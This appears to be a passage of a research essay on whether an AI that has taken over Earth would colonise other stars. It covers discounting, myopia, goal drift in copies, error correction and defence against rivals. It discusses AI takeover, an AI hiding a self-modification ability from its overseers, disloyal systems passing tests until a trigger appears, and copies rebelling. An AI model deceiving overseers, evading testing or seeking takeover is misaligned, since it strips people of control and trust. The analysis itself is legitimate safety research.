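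Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future* that an AI that discounts by its own experienced time could avoid this problem by suspending itself while probes do the colonizing. Five million years would then pass without reducing the weight it gives to the result. The AI would have to trust the machines it left running, but its discounting would not keep it at home.

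### The highest rate at which a launch pays

It is easier to see when discounting prevents expansion by looking at one launch at a time. Let C be the value of what the launch uses up, and V the value, on arrival, of what it gains after τ years, allowing for the chance of failure. Launching pays if

V e^(−δτ) > C,

so the highest discount rate at which it pays is ln(V/C)/τ.

| Journey | Years | V/C | Highest rate per year | Weight then halves every |
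|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years at half light speed | 20 | 10⁶ | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 10 light years at a tenth of light speed | 100 | 10⁶ | 0.14 | 5 years |
| 10 light years at 1% of light speed | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 0.014 | 50 years |
| Andromeda at half light speed | 5 million | 10¹² | 5.5×10⁻⁶ | 125,000 years |
| Andromeda at a tenth of light speed | 25 million | 10¹² | 1.1×10⁻⁶ | 630,000 years |

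The values of V/C are illustrative, but a million is cautious for a nearby star if the AI wants energy. A star like the Sun gives off a trillion times the launch energy of a fission probe in about three months. The ratio also matters much less than the travel time, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Raising V/C for Andromeda from 10¹² to 10²⁹, because one probe could eventually claim a whole galaxy, would increase the highest acceptable rate only to about 1.3×10⁻⁵.

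An AI that valued next year just over half as much as this year would be far more impatient than any ordinary investor, but it would still send a fast probe to a nearby star. It would need to be about 125,000 times more patient to send one to Andromeda.

At a wide range of intermediate discount rates, an AI would fill the Milky Way but never leave it. An agent that discounts exponentially doesn't change its plans just because time passes, so if a launch from the Sun to a star 20 years away is worthwhile, a similar launch is worthwhile from that star, and from the next. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year gives practically no weight to the far side of the galaxy, but it could still get there, because each launch is worthwhile for the next star alone.

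With V/C at a million, the same AI would accept a flight of up to about 1,400 years, which is 700 light years at half the speed of light. The Large Magellanic Cloud, a satellite galaxy of the Milky Way, is about 160,000 light years away. The AI might be able to stop at stray stars along the way, since only the longest gap between stops matters, but a single gap of several thousand light years would stop it.

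### When only home counts

This assumes that the AI values what happens at the new star as soon as its machines start work there. It might instead value only results that reach the solar system, such as answers to mathematical questions. A signal from a star ten light years away takes ten years to return, so the total delay would be 30 years and the highest acceptable rate would fall from 0.69 to 0.46.

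This AI would keep expanding even as results took longer to get home. A colony 1,000 light years away that uses its resources for a launch gives up results that would have taken 1,000 years to get home. The same signal delay applies to the results given up and the results gained, so it cancels, and the next star outwards again adds only 30 years. Distance would stop the expansion only if launches used up something that the solar system had to supply, or if more answers were of little use at home.

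Bringing matter back from ten light years away at 1% of light speed takes 1,000 years, which lowers the highest acceptable discount rate to about 0.014. Every additional ten light years adds another 1,000 years, so an AI that wanted matter delivered to the Sun would stay much closer to it.

An AI that values only the reward signal that one particular machine receives gains nothing directly from a copy elsewhere that receives the same signal. Another star could still help it defend or fuel that machine, but it might not need that help for billions of years. So such an AI would probably stay local if it discounted future reward by even one part in a million per year.

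Other agents might still persuade an AI with a short horizon to act for a distant payoff. Redwood Research finds it "worryingly likely" that outside parties could influence reward-seeking AIs by promising them later reward. One example is a misaligned AI that has already taken over and retrospectively rewards others for their help. But an AI that already controlled its own reward signal would be hard to tempt unless it was promised something it could not give itself.

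### Reasons for discounting

PhilGoetz's rate comes from what investors earn, and investors may discount for reasons that an AI would not share. A commenter on his post, Steve_Rayhawk, distinguished between people who simply care less about later outcomes and people who want money early so they can invest it. The second reason lasts only as long as the investments keep growing. If energy use grew at PhilGoetz's rate, doubling every ten years, it would rise from humanity's present level to the Sun's whole output in about 440 years. After that, an AI would mostly have to leave the solar system to use more energy, so one that had discounted only because it could grow faster at home would have a reason to expand.

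Limited foresight can also look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) studies perfectly patient agents who must estimate the value of future events. Such an agent may reasonably trust its estimates about tomorrow more than its estimates about the next century. For a superintelligence, this should be a weak reason to stay local, since the output of an ordinary star is relatively easy to forecast.

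Danger is another common reason for discounting the future. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that exponential discounting suits an agent that has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. An AI that wants paperclips does care, because paperclips still count toward its goal after it is gone. A 1% yearly risk of destruction in the solar system would therefore give it more reason to start colonies elsewhere as backups.

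A danger that threatened everything the AI built anywhere would reduce the value of distant gains, but the AI's uncertainty about the danger matters more than its best estimate. *The discount rate is not zero* describes a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, that when the true discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate governs the long run. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 99% chance that everything it builds faces a 1% yearly risk of ruin, and a 1% chance that there is no such risk. Its overall chance of surviving five million years is still about 1%, nearly all of it from the second possibility, so a journey with a V/C of 10¹² would be well worth making.

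The economist Christian Gollier objected that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the highest possible rate dominate in the long run. His objection matters for uncertain interest rates, but it has less force here because the weights in the example are probabilities of survival, which should be averaged. Uncertainty would not lower the long-run discount rate of an AI that had a fixed preference for earlier outcomes and knew its own discount rate.

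### An AI that disagrees with its later self

Economists mostly use exponential discounting, but Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that the usual definition of rationality doesn't require it. They give the example of an agent that weights money t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it would rather have 30 on Wednesday than 16 on Tuesday, because 30/3 is more than 16/2. On Tuesday, without having learned anything new, it switches to preferring the 16, because the 30 is now worth only 15 to it.

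Lattimore and Hutter showed that an agent's plans stay the same in every situation if and only if the relative weights it gives any two future dates never change as it gets older. If the weights depend solely on the delay from the present, only exponential discounting meets this condition. But an agent could also attach fixed weights to calendar dates, and then any pattern of weights meets it. PhilGoetz defended exponential discounting as the only self-consistent choice, which is true only for agents whose weights depend solely on delay.

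An AI that discounts hyperbolically might place a high value on reaching Andromeda and still never launch. Suppose it weights outcomes t years away by 1/(1 + t), the journey takes five million years, and the AI values arrival at V and the resources used at launch at C, with V/C at 10¹². Even after discounting, arrival is worth about 200,000 times as much to the AI as those resources. But waiting a year halves the weight on the resources, which saves 0.5C as the AI sees it today, while arriving a year later loses only 0.04C. The AI therefore prefers to launch next year. When next year comes, it makes the same comparison and prefers the year after.

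Miller and Yampolskiy use the economists' distinction between naive agents, who don't foresee that they will keep changing their plans, and sophisticated agents, who do. In this example, a naive AI would put off the launch forever. A sophisticated AI would know that it couldn't rely on its later self to launch the probe. It would rather launch at once than wait more than 24 years, so it should launch within a few decades.

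The AI could also change its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change, so that the AI's later selves keep the weights it has today. An AI that did this would schedule the Andromeda launch for about four years later and keep to that date. Its discount rate would also fall over time, reaching about one in a million per year after a million years, which is low enough for much longer journeys.

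Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI might not make the change, including that its developers might have blocked it or that the AI might dislike altering itself. A weak AI might also hide the ability from the people in charge of it, though an AI that already controlled Earth would have no need to. They also suggest that an AI might postpone the change because every nanosecond of delay in expanding puts some galaxies out of reach. By Ord's figures, a nanosecond's delay loses about six parts in 10²⁷ of the reachable region, so this could hardly justify postponing the change for long.

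The AI might instead hold its later self to its current plan by leaving that self with less intelligence or information, so that following the plan would seem safer than making a new one. This is risky for an AI that has to manage a solar system. Launching a self-replicating probe is a better commitment, because the later self can't easily call it back.

A copy of the AI sent away at 99% of light speed would age a seventh as much as the AI that stayed home. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that if the two AIs' preferences depended on elapsed time, they could come to prefer different trade-offs even though they started with the same preferences.

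An AI might also change its preferences to cooperate or bargain better with others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that it could have an instrumental drive to do this. If so, an AI that takes over Earth with one discount rate might not keep that rate when it has someone to bargain with.

### Myopic agents

Light takes 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. An AI that cared only about the next year could gain nothing there, however good its probes were, so its own motives would give it no reason to launch. A longer horizon, even if finite, might not keep an AI at home. An AI that always cared about the next 100 years could benefit from a star 20 years away. Once there, its copy would care about the 100 years after its arrival and could launch again. Like the moderate discounter, it could fill the galaxy one star at a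 time.

A moving horizon can also lead an agent to procrastinate. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. If it looks only two steps ahead, it always sees a slightly better reward one step away, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. A horizon with a fixed end date avoids this, but after that date the agent is indifferent to everything, so nobody could predict whether it would launch.

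An AI with a very short horizon would also be less likely to have taken over Earth, because a takeover usually requires sacrificing something now for control later. It might still take over if it could do so fast enough or if each step brought an immediate reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly compares AIs that care only about the reward from a single action with AIs that care about a whole episode of training. The first kind might be less likely to take over, but both behave the same way in typical cases, so developers could end up with either without knowing which.

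Some researchers want to build myopic AI deliberately, since an agent that never gives up anything now for a later gain would have little reason to deceive its developers. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains why this is difficult, using the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. A properly myopic agent should always press it. But the agent might reason that its earlier selves think as it does, so if it doesn't press the button, they probably didn't either, and it avoids losing 10 points. Or it might be unsure which episode it is in, and not press the button in case it is in one where it would lose the 10 points.

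Similar reasoning could lead a myopic AI to launch probes for the benefit of its successors, as its predecessors might have done for it. The argument is weaker here because the AI can check whether its predecessors launched any. If it finds no probes, launching some now won't change what its predecessors did. To launch probes anyway, it would need a decision theory that required it to follow the policy it would have wanted all its selves to follow, even after seeing that the earlier ones had not.

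Salamon describes another way a short horizon might fail. An AI that cares only about the next second's reward won't plan an escape that takes several seconds, but it may tamper with the clock that measures the second. If it had a more robust notion of time built in, it might spend all its effort trying to invent a time machine.

### Does capable planning bring long-term goals with it?

evhub (2021), in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, defended the idea that a very capable AI can be myopic. His proposal separates what an AI thinks about from what it wants. The AI's only aim would be to produce an output as close as possible to what some trusted process would have produced, such as a person with many simulated copies of themselves to consult. To get the output right, the AI might have to work out the effects of a machine over many years, but it would not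 want those effects for their own sake.

Yudkowsky replied that the work itself requires looking far ahead. If a system designs a machine that has precisely chosen effects hours or days later, something in the system has planned for those effects, whatever its parts are like. The commenter dxu added that the AI would either imitate the trusted process too poorly to do the useful work, or imitate it fully and reproduce any dangerous planning in it. evhub agreed that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, and said the answer was to choose a process that wasn't deceptive.

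The two sides agree that a useful system would have to reason about distant consequences. They disagree about whether anyone could build one that did this well without it also coming to want some of those consequences, and nobody in the exchange offers an experiment that would settle the question. The disagreement matters less for expansion than for deception, because an AI can expand without having long-term goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical myopic imitator that sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips. At each moment it is only trying to do what a human would do now, so it would also launch probes if it mistakenly thought a human would.

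A myopic AI also has little reason to make its successors myopic. Suppose an AI that cares only about the next hour builds an assistant, and the quickest assistant to build has long-term goals. As long as the assistant helps during that hour, the AI does not care what the assistant does afterwards. evhub thinks that preventing an AI from building non-myopic agents or becoming one is not that hard, and cites a decision theory called LCDT as proof that it is possible. Under LCDT, an agent chooses as if its actions could not influence other agents. But developers who had failed to give an AI the goals they intended might also fail to build in this safeguard.

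An AI with long-term goals would tend to preserve them, but one that cares only about the next hour has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests several ways an ambitious goal could appear among AIs that had only narrow ones. It could arise by chance, from an especially ambitious task, or when an AI reconsiders its aims because the reward it used to seek no longer makes sense, and it might need to arise only once.

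Myopia could keep an AI in the solar system permanently only if something actively maintained the myopia. Suppose a myopic AI rebuilt part of itself every day, with a one-in-a-million chance each time of acquiring a lasting long-term goal. After 1,900 years, it would be more likely than not to have one. A probe would need much longer than that to cross the galaxy.

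## Whether an AI could trust its distant copies

Even a very patient AI might hesitate to launch probes it could not control once they left. The table shows how long a signal takes to travel from Earth to a machine and back, and how much control that delay would allow.

| Location of the machine | Signal there and back | What the AI on Earth could do |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | Operate the machine directly, with a lag |
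| Neptune | About 8 hours | Approve its plans each day |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | Set general policy and send updates |
| The centre of the galaxy | About 52,000 years | Decide what to launch, and little else |

An AI could send messages to its distant copies faster than it could send force. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, the news would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and probes sent in response at half the speed of light would take another 8.5 years to arrive. If the colony doubled its industry every year, that industry would by then be nearly 7,000 times its size at the start of the rebellion.

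Delays inside the solar system could matter too. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would experience the wait for a reply from the Moon as 43 minutes, and from Neptune as most of a year.

### Why a government might ban colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson imagines a future world government that manages economic competition, population growth and the drift of values. Independent colonies could undo this control by letting their populations grow rapidly, adopting different values or outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

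The government could try to keep its colonies under tight control, but colonists light years away can't wait for approval of every decision. A single colony that escapes control and keeps spreading can also undo the government's success in controlling all the others. An escape becomes more likely as colonies multiply, move farther apart and get better technology, so Hanson thinks the government may ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit. The ban would leave it at a great disadvantage if it ever met a civilization that had expanded, but he suspects that a danger perhaps a billion years away would have little influence on the decision.

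One of his readers doubts that any ban could hold forever, since thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. If the chance of an escape were one in a million each year, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million.

An AI in sole control of Earth has no population that wants to leave, and it probably doesn't care about status. It can ban colonies just by not building any more probes. But it might still fear that its own machines' goals would drift or that the machines would compete with each other, which could be dangerous even within the solar system. For example, a factory near Neptune whose goals had changed could launch its own probes.

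A single escape is also less of a disaster for some AIs than for Hanson's government. If a paperclip maximizer's colony defects, the AI loses that star's paperclips, but it would not have had them if it had stayed home. Even in the worst case, where a defecting colony is certain to return and conquer the solar system, settling one star like the Sun would increase the expected number of paperclips if the chance of defection was below 50%, ignoring the few resources used in the launch. An AI with a satiable goal has almost nothing to gain from the star, so a far smaller risk could be enough to keep it at home.

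### Copies that turn on the original

*Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself*, an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such risks would keep an AI at home. If one AI can take over a world, other agents with similar abilities can try to take over from it, because more power would help them with whatever they were doing. Nearly all attempts would fail, but a large fleet could make a great many.

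The post gives several reasons to doubt that an AI could reliably supervise its distant agents. Weaker agents are easier to control but accomplish less, and a supervisor that defects may take its subordinates with it. An AI that watched every agent itself would have less capacity for other work, including defence. Agents could also use signal delays to organize a coup before the AI could react. A rational AI might therefore barricade itself on one planet or in an even smaller space. The post suggests that this could explain why nobody sees machines from elsewhere.

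A reader objected that the AI could send an exact copy of itself, which would have the right goals by default, and leave most of the work to simpler machines. Several copies could watch one another, and a rogue copy would hold only one star system, surrounded by loyal neighbours. The author replied that this would nearly always work, but that copies in different places would develop slightly different interests. One might decide it had found a better way to pursue their common goal and persuade others to join it. Fighting them would then divert resources from policing the loyal copies, so more of those could rebel.

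A single successful rebellion would be enough for the rebels, as the author thinks, only if it could bring down the other colonies. Suppose an AI has 1,000 colonies and each has an independent 1% chance of defecting. Some will almost certainly defect, but the chance that most of them do is negligible. The rebels need a way to win over other colonies, a flaw that all the colonies share, or weapons that make attack much easier than defence. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, although an attacker might have enough resources for long-range weapons that destroyed the colony rather than capturing it.

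If the post is right, the AI would have trouble well before it reached another star. It could hardly run a Dyson swarm without relying on a huge number of machines, some of them many light-minutes apart. The post's argument implies that the AI would use much less than the solar system's resources. But it is hard to see how the AI could have taken over Earth without trusting some of its subordinates.

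### How far checking can reduce copying errors

An AI's goals would travel as data, which is easy to protect. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI could preserve complicated goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If a machine stores several copies of the same data and uses the majority version, the chance that random damage alters the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes do this with only modest extra storage, and a machine can protect its calculations by running each step on several pieces of hardware.

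Suppose one copy in a million has an error that changes the probe's goals, and each inspection before launch misses one such error in a thousand. With k independent inspections, the chance of launching a corrupted probe is 10^(−6−3k). The table gives the expected number of corrupted launches if the AI makes one copy for each of the 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, or for each star in four billion galaxies with that many stars each.

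| Independent inspections | Chance per copy | Corrupted launches, Milky Way | Corrupted launches, four billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 4×10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 4×10¹¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 4×10⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4 |
| 7 | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 4×10⁻⁷ |

A corrupted probe also passes its error on to its descendants. If crossing the galaxy took 10,000 successive copyings with no inspections, about 1 in 100 colonies on the far side would have inherited an error. One inspection would reduce this to 1 in 100,000.

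If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a shared fault, such as a flaw in the checking software, defeats all of a probe's inspections at once, the chance of an undetected error per copy can't fall below 10⁻¹⁵. That would be low enough for one galaxy but not for four billion. Identical designs make errors easier to find, because any difference between two probes is suspicious, but they also give every probe the same design flaws.

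*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) suggests combining error correction with a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often most human cells can divide. With a cap of 100, a corrupted line of probes would soon die out, unless the error had also disabled the counter. But the cap would also limit uncorrupted probes, which would get only 1,000 light years from Earth if each generation travelled ten light years.

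Error-correcting codes don't protect machine tools. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that cutting, welding and weighing are never perfectly accurate, so a probe's descendants could deteriorate until they could no longer reproduce, even if their software never changed. A factory might prevent this by calibrating its tools against something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom. Poor tools also seem more likely to produce probes that break down than probes that rebel.

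A corrupted probe could do harm without planning to rebel. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers a mutation that damages a probe's ability to recognize its own kind, so it consumes its parents for materials. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that such predators could never catch all the other probes, because they start behind the frontier, have the same top speed and must also stop to copy themselves. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled predators and prey moving through a network of stars and found many stable outcomes in which large numbers of the original probes survived.

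A superintelligence could also choose to attempt only tasks well within its abilities. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough* argues that it could use spare resources for backups and safety, so that small errors cancel out instead of building up. This is plausible for copying errors, because the AI knows exactly what the copy should look like.

### Copies that learn different things

Two perfect copies of an AI will have different experiences as soon as one of them leaves. The copy that leaves has to learn about its new surroundings, and Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction doesn't prevent changes that result from processing information correctly. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it might learn indefinitely without altering them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if an AI's values are too, experience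 might shift them.

Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change, so two copies of a paperclip maximizer might come to disagree about whether a simulated paperclip counts. If an AI wants its own survival or reward, even exact copies would have conflicting interests from the start, because each would want those things for itself.

Finnveden and colleagues propose storing an unchanged copy of the original mind and running it for important decisions. Several such copies could receive the evidence in different orders, to test whether they reach the same conclusion. Systems doing everyday work could be reset often to a well-tested state and supervised by systems that had learned less. If a line of thought kept causing disagreement, a cautious institution could avoid it, or even give up philosophy.

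They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They assume that someone has solved the problem of giving AIs the intended goals, and they don't discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. However, a misaligned AI could avoid much of the problem by copying itself exactly, since the copy would start with the same goals even if neither fully understood them. The problem would return if the AI wanted to send a smaller or more intelligent version of itself.

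If five restarted minds each had an independent 1% chance of getting a decision wrong, a majority would get it wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But a misleading argument that persuaded one of them might persuade all five.

As another safeguard, Finnveden and colleagues would have one central body interpret a complicated goal where possible, because separate interpreters might drift into conflict. A colony thousands of light years away could not wait for that body's rulings, but it could carry a copy of the stored mind. Home and colony could then each predict the other's decisions without exchanging messages, by consulting the same mind about the other's likely circumstances. These predictions would get worse as the colony encountered things that home had not imagined.

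The AI could also test a copy before launch by simulating emergencies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. An exact copy would have little reason to deceive the original this way unless its goals were about itself.

Drift through learning is therefore harder to rule out than copying errors, and nobody has tested any of these safeguards for even a century. This gives an AI that would lose heavily from a single rebellion reason to look for ways to use other stars without sending a full copy of itself.

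### Between staying home and settling the galaxy

The AI could send machines that can't learn. They would mine, build and copy themselves by following fixed instructions, including a large library of plans for different kinds of planets. If they kept spreading, the AI would still have expanded. Experience would not change their goals, but they would fail wherever the plans didn't fit, and they might be unable to defend what they built against a more flexible opponent.

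The AI might instead place a few dormant backups at nearby stars. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* describes civilizations that stay quiet and keep backups. If a backup switched on only after a thousand years without signals from home, it would have little time to diverge while the original still existed, though a faulty receiver could switch it on too early.

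An AI could also collect resources and send them home without founding independent colonies. In the comments on a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman suggested moving matter through the galaxy along slow orbits over many millions of years. He thought a civilization could send back the mass of Jupiter by fusing only a moderate part of it. Accelerating Jupiter's mass to a thousandth of the speed of light takes about 9×10³⁷ joules, which is the Sun's output for 7,000 years. Fusing one part in 14,000 of the planet would release that much energy, assuming the planet is all hydrogen and ignoring losses and the energy needed for braking. At that speed, a ten-light-year journey would take 10,000 years.

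The AI would use resources shipped home less efficiently than if it built its machines where the resources were, but it would keep direct control over their use. A mission to collect them could still be dangerous, because a machine that can launch a planet's worth of hydrogen has most of what it needs to found a colony, and could aim some of the hydrogen at the AI. The AI could make the machine depend on chips from home, which would stop a rebellion unless the machine learned to make its own. An AI that sent only such missions would count as staying local, even if it stripped several nearby stars.

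### Who ends up at the frontier

If distant copies do drift, the ones that spread fastest may take the most territory. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. On these assumptions, after enough generations, only colonists that have spread at the highest sustainable average speed remain at the leading edge.

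Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T the time between them. Let N be the number of probes that a colony launches, and A the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. Selection then favours the strategy with the highest

x/T, provided that N/A ≥ 1.

In Hanson's solution, each colony at the leading edge has an average of exactly one surviving successor, even if it launches a trillion probes. If colonies there averaged two, some could pull ahead by launching earlier or aiming farther and accepting more losses. Colonists who spend resources on anything that doesn't increase their speed, including the goal they were sent out to serve, fall behind.

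The AI that launched the first probes might be able to prevent this early on. In the 2008 version, Hanson says that a centre that is still growing or innovating quickly could overrun early deviants with richer and more advanced forces, but that the frontier gets out of reach as growth and innovation slow. He gives at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions will apply to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

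Even then, the original goals might survive behind the frontier. Selection only weakly disfavors leaving a few settlers at each star, so the goals pursued in the interior depend largely on what the first colonists happened to leave there.

Shulman replied in his 2012 post that a civilization with other goals can expand almost as fast as one that cares only about speed. It can race to the farthest galaxies first and pursue its real aims afterwards. Its probes only need to carry a little extra data on what to do at the end. He estimates that this extra data might slow them by a trillionth, leaving them a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years.

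Whether such a small handicap matters depends on how far the civilizations can expand. If they start ten light years apart, the slower one has a ten-light-year lead in its own direction. If it expands a trillionth slower, it would lose that lead only after ten trillion light years, far beyond the edge of the reachable universe. If it expands a millionth slower, it would lose the lead after ten million light years, only about four times the distance to Andromeda. So Shulman's conclusion depends on the handicap being extremely small, though he also expects error correction to prevent most of the mutation that Hanson's model requires.

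Hanson agreed in the comments that the strategy could work for a civilization that controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

*Space races* adds that Hanson's selection needs many generations, and long-range probes go through few. Crossing the Milky Way in ten-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations. Crossing four billion light years in Olson's longest hops (60 million light years each) takes only about 67, plus any generations of copying inside each galaxy. An AI worried about faster mutants could therefore use long hops. If all its probes started with the same well-protected goals, selection might have too little variety to work on.

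### The case for staying compact

An AI that trusted its copies completely might still think better if it stayed small. A signal can cross a one-metre computer 300 million times a second and a computer the size of Earth about 24 times a second. Crossing a Dyson swarm as wide as Earth's orbit takes 17 minutes. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that a sufficiently complex intelligence can hardly move part of itself far enough away for such delays to matter. They expect advanced civilizations to resemble city-states more than empires.

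In their account, a civilization would move as a compact whole towards the cold outskirts of the galaxy. The minimum energy needed to process a bit of information is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 10 kelvin could in principle do ten times as much with each joule as one at 100 kelvin. An AI that moved this way would leave the solar system without spreading through the galaxy.

Ćirković and Bradbury assume that all advanced civilizations try to process information as efficiently as possible, and they acknowledge that this is their most controversial assumption. The assumption would be false of an AI that wanted paperclips. Communication delay also matters much less for work that divides easily. An AI looking for large prime numbers could give each star its own range to search, and wait for the results or never collect them. It could build many compact minds instead of one large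 one, although it would then have to trust them.

John Smart takes the idea further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), which proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space". They would compute in ever smaller and denser systems until they lived in something like a black hole. Compressed almost that far, the Sun would be about six kilometres across, a distance light covers in 20 microseconds. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he adds that a few astrophysicists have speculated that such places might connect civilizations, apparently instantly.

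Smart compares this process to the development of an organism. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls civilizations that stay in ordinary space developmental failures and expects them to be very rare. But if ten million civilizations had arisen and one in a million failed this way, ten might still expand. The comparison with organisms is also weak evidence about an AI whose goals came from a training process on Earth.

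Density would not necessarily remove the motive to expand either. An AI that wanted unlimited computation could compress other stars as well as its own. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips or keep one button pressed would gain nothing by retreating into a black hole, because it could no longer affect the paperclips or the button from there.

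## How rivals would change the choice

An AI that had no use for other stars might still claim them to keep somebody else out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI that wanted to defend just one thing until the end of time would prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years later. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Naudé (2023) quotes a similar argument by Miller and Felton. They argue that even a peaceful species should realize that evolution could produce an aggressive one elsewhere, so colonizing the neighbourhood might be prudent self-defence.

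### What the defensive argument assumes

Let q be the chance that a hostile rival ever arrives. Let h₁ be the chance that the AI would hold out with only the solar system, and h₂ the chance with more territory. Claiming the territory then improves the odds of keeping the protected thing by

q × (h₂ − h₁).

Suppose more territory would raise an AI's chance of holding out against a rival from 10% to 60%. If q, the chance of facing such a rival, is 1%, expanding improves the AI's overall chance of survival by half a percentage point, enough to outweigh a small risk of rebellion by its own copies. If q is one in a billion, the improvement is only 5×10⁻¹⁰, and even a one-in-a-million risk of rebellion would be a good reason to stay home.

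The argument also holds only if attack and defence are fairly evenly balanced. Extra territory wouldn't help the AI if attackers always won, and it wouldn't need any beyond the solar system if defenders did.

Distance helps a defender against an invasion. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that invasion ships must carry fuel for braking, while projectiles meant only to destroy need none. For Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, carrying enough fuel to stop from half the speed of light multiplies the launch mass by about a million, so destroying a place could take far less mass than capturing it.

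A target would get no warning of a laser attack, because nothing travels faster than the beam. But 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that also publishes on long-term risks, explains that an attacker can't re-aim a laser beam after firing it. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could hit a star, because its path is predictable, but not a target that keeps changing course. In empty space, changing an object's speed by one metre per second would shift its position by about 500 times the distance from Earth to the Sun over 2.5 million years. An AI with one small thing to protect might therefore do better to keep it moving than to conquer a galaxy.

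Holding territory also denies a rival somewhere to build. An invader that stops at an unclaimed star ten light years away can turn the star's planets into weapons and attack from close range. If the AI holds every star within 1,000 light years, an invader would have to do this at least 1,000 light years away.

The AI could start by only watching for rivals. Sending one of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes to each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars would take about as much launch energy as the Sun gives off in 12 milliseconds. Probes that built nothing wouldn't count as expansion. They could report a rival but not stop it, so the AI would also have to be able to send force in time.

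A defender gains little from territory beyond a certain distance, because reinforcements from there would arrive too late to matter. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider two large civilizations whose borders touch. Each can call only on the part of its territory that news of the conflict has reached, so they would have almost equal forces at the border even if one was much larger overall.

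An AI inside an older power's territory would be in more danger. Sandberg and colleagues reason that as the older power's call for help spread, the number of attackers arriving each year would grow with the square of time, t. They calculate that the total number needed to conquer a small domain of radius r rises as r², while the domain's value rises as r³, so growing would make it a more attractive target. But they seem to have inverted an exponent. If the defenders' strength is proportional to their volume, attackers overwhelm them when t² outgrows r³, so t grows as r^(3/2), not r^(2/3). The total number of attackers needed, which grows as t³, then rises as r^4.5. Doubling the radius would make the domain eight times as valuable but require about 23 times as many attackers, so growth would protect it.

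The expansion of space also limits how long outsiders remain a danger. Sandberg and colleagues compare the growing distances between groups of galaxies to moats. On Ord's figures, nothing from outside the Local Group could reach it after about 150 billion years. An AI that settled the Local Group and held it until then would face no further threat from outside rivals, provided that dark energy stays constant. An AI that wants to be secure "until the end of time" therefore has a reason to claim the Local Group, which has perhaps 55 galaxies, but a much weaker reason to claim billions of galaxies.

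### When two expanding domains meet

An AI that wants as much as possible loses whatever a rival reaches first. Olson models two civilizations that expand in all directions at the same constant speed relative to the local galaxies. The civilization that reaches a place first owns it, and they neither share nor fight.

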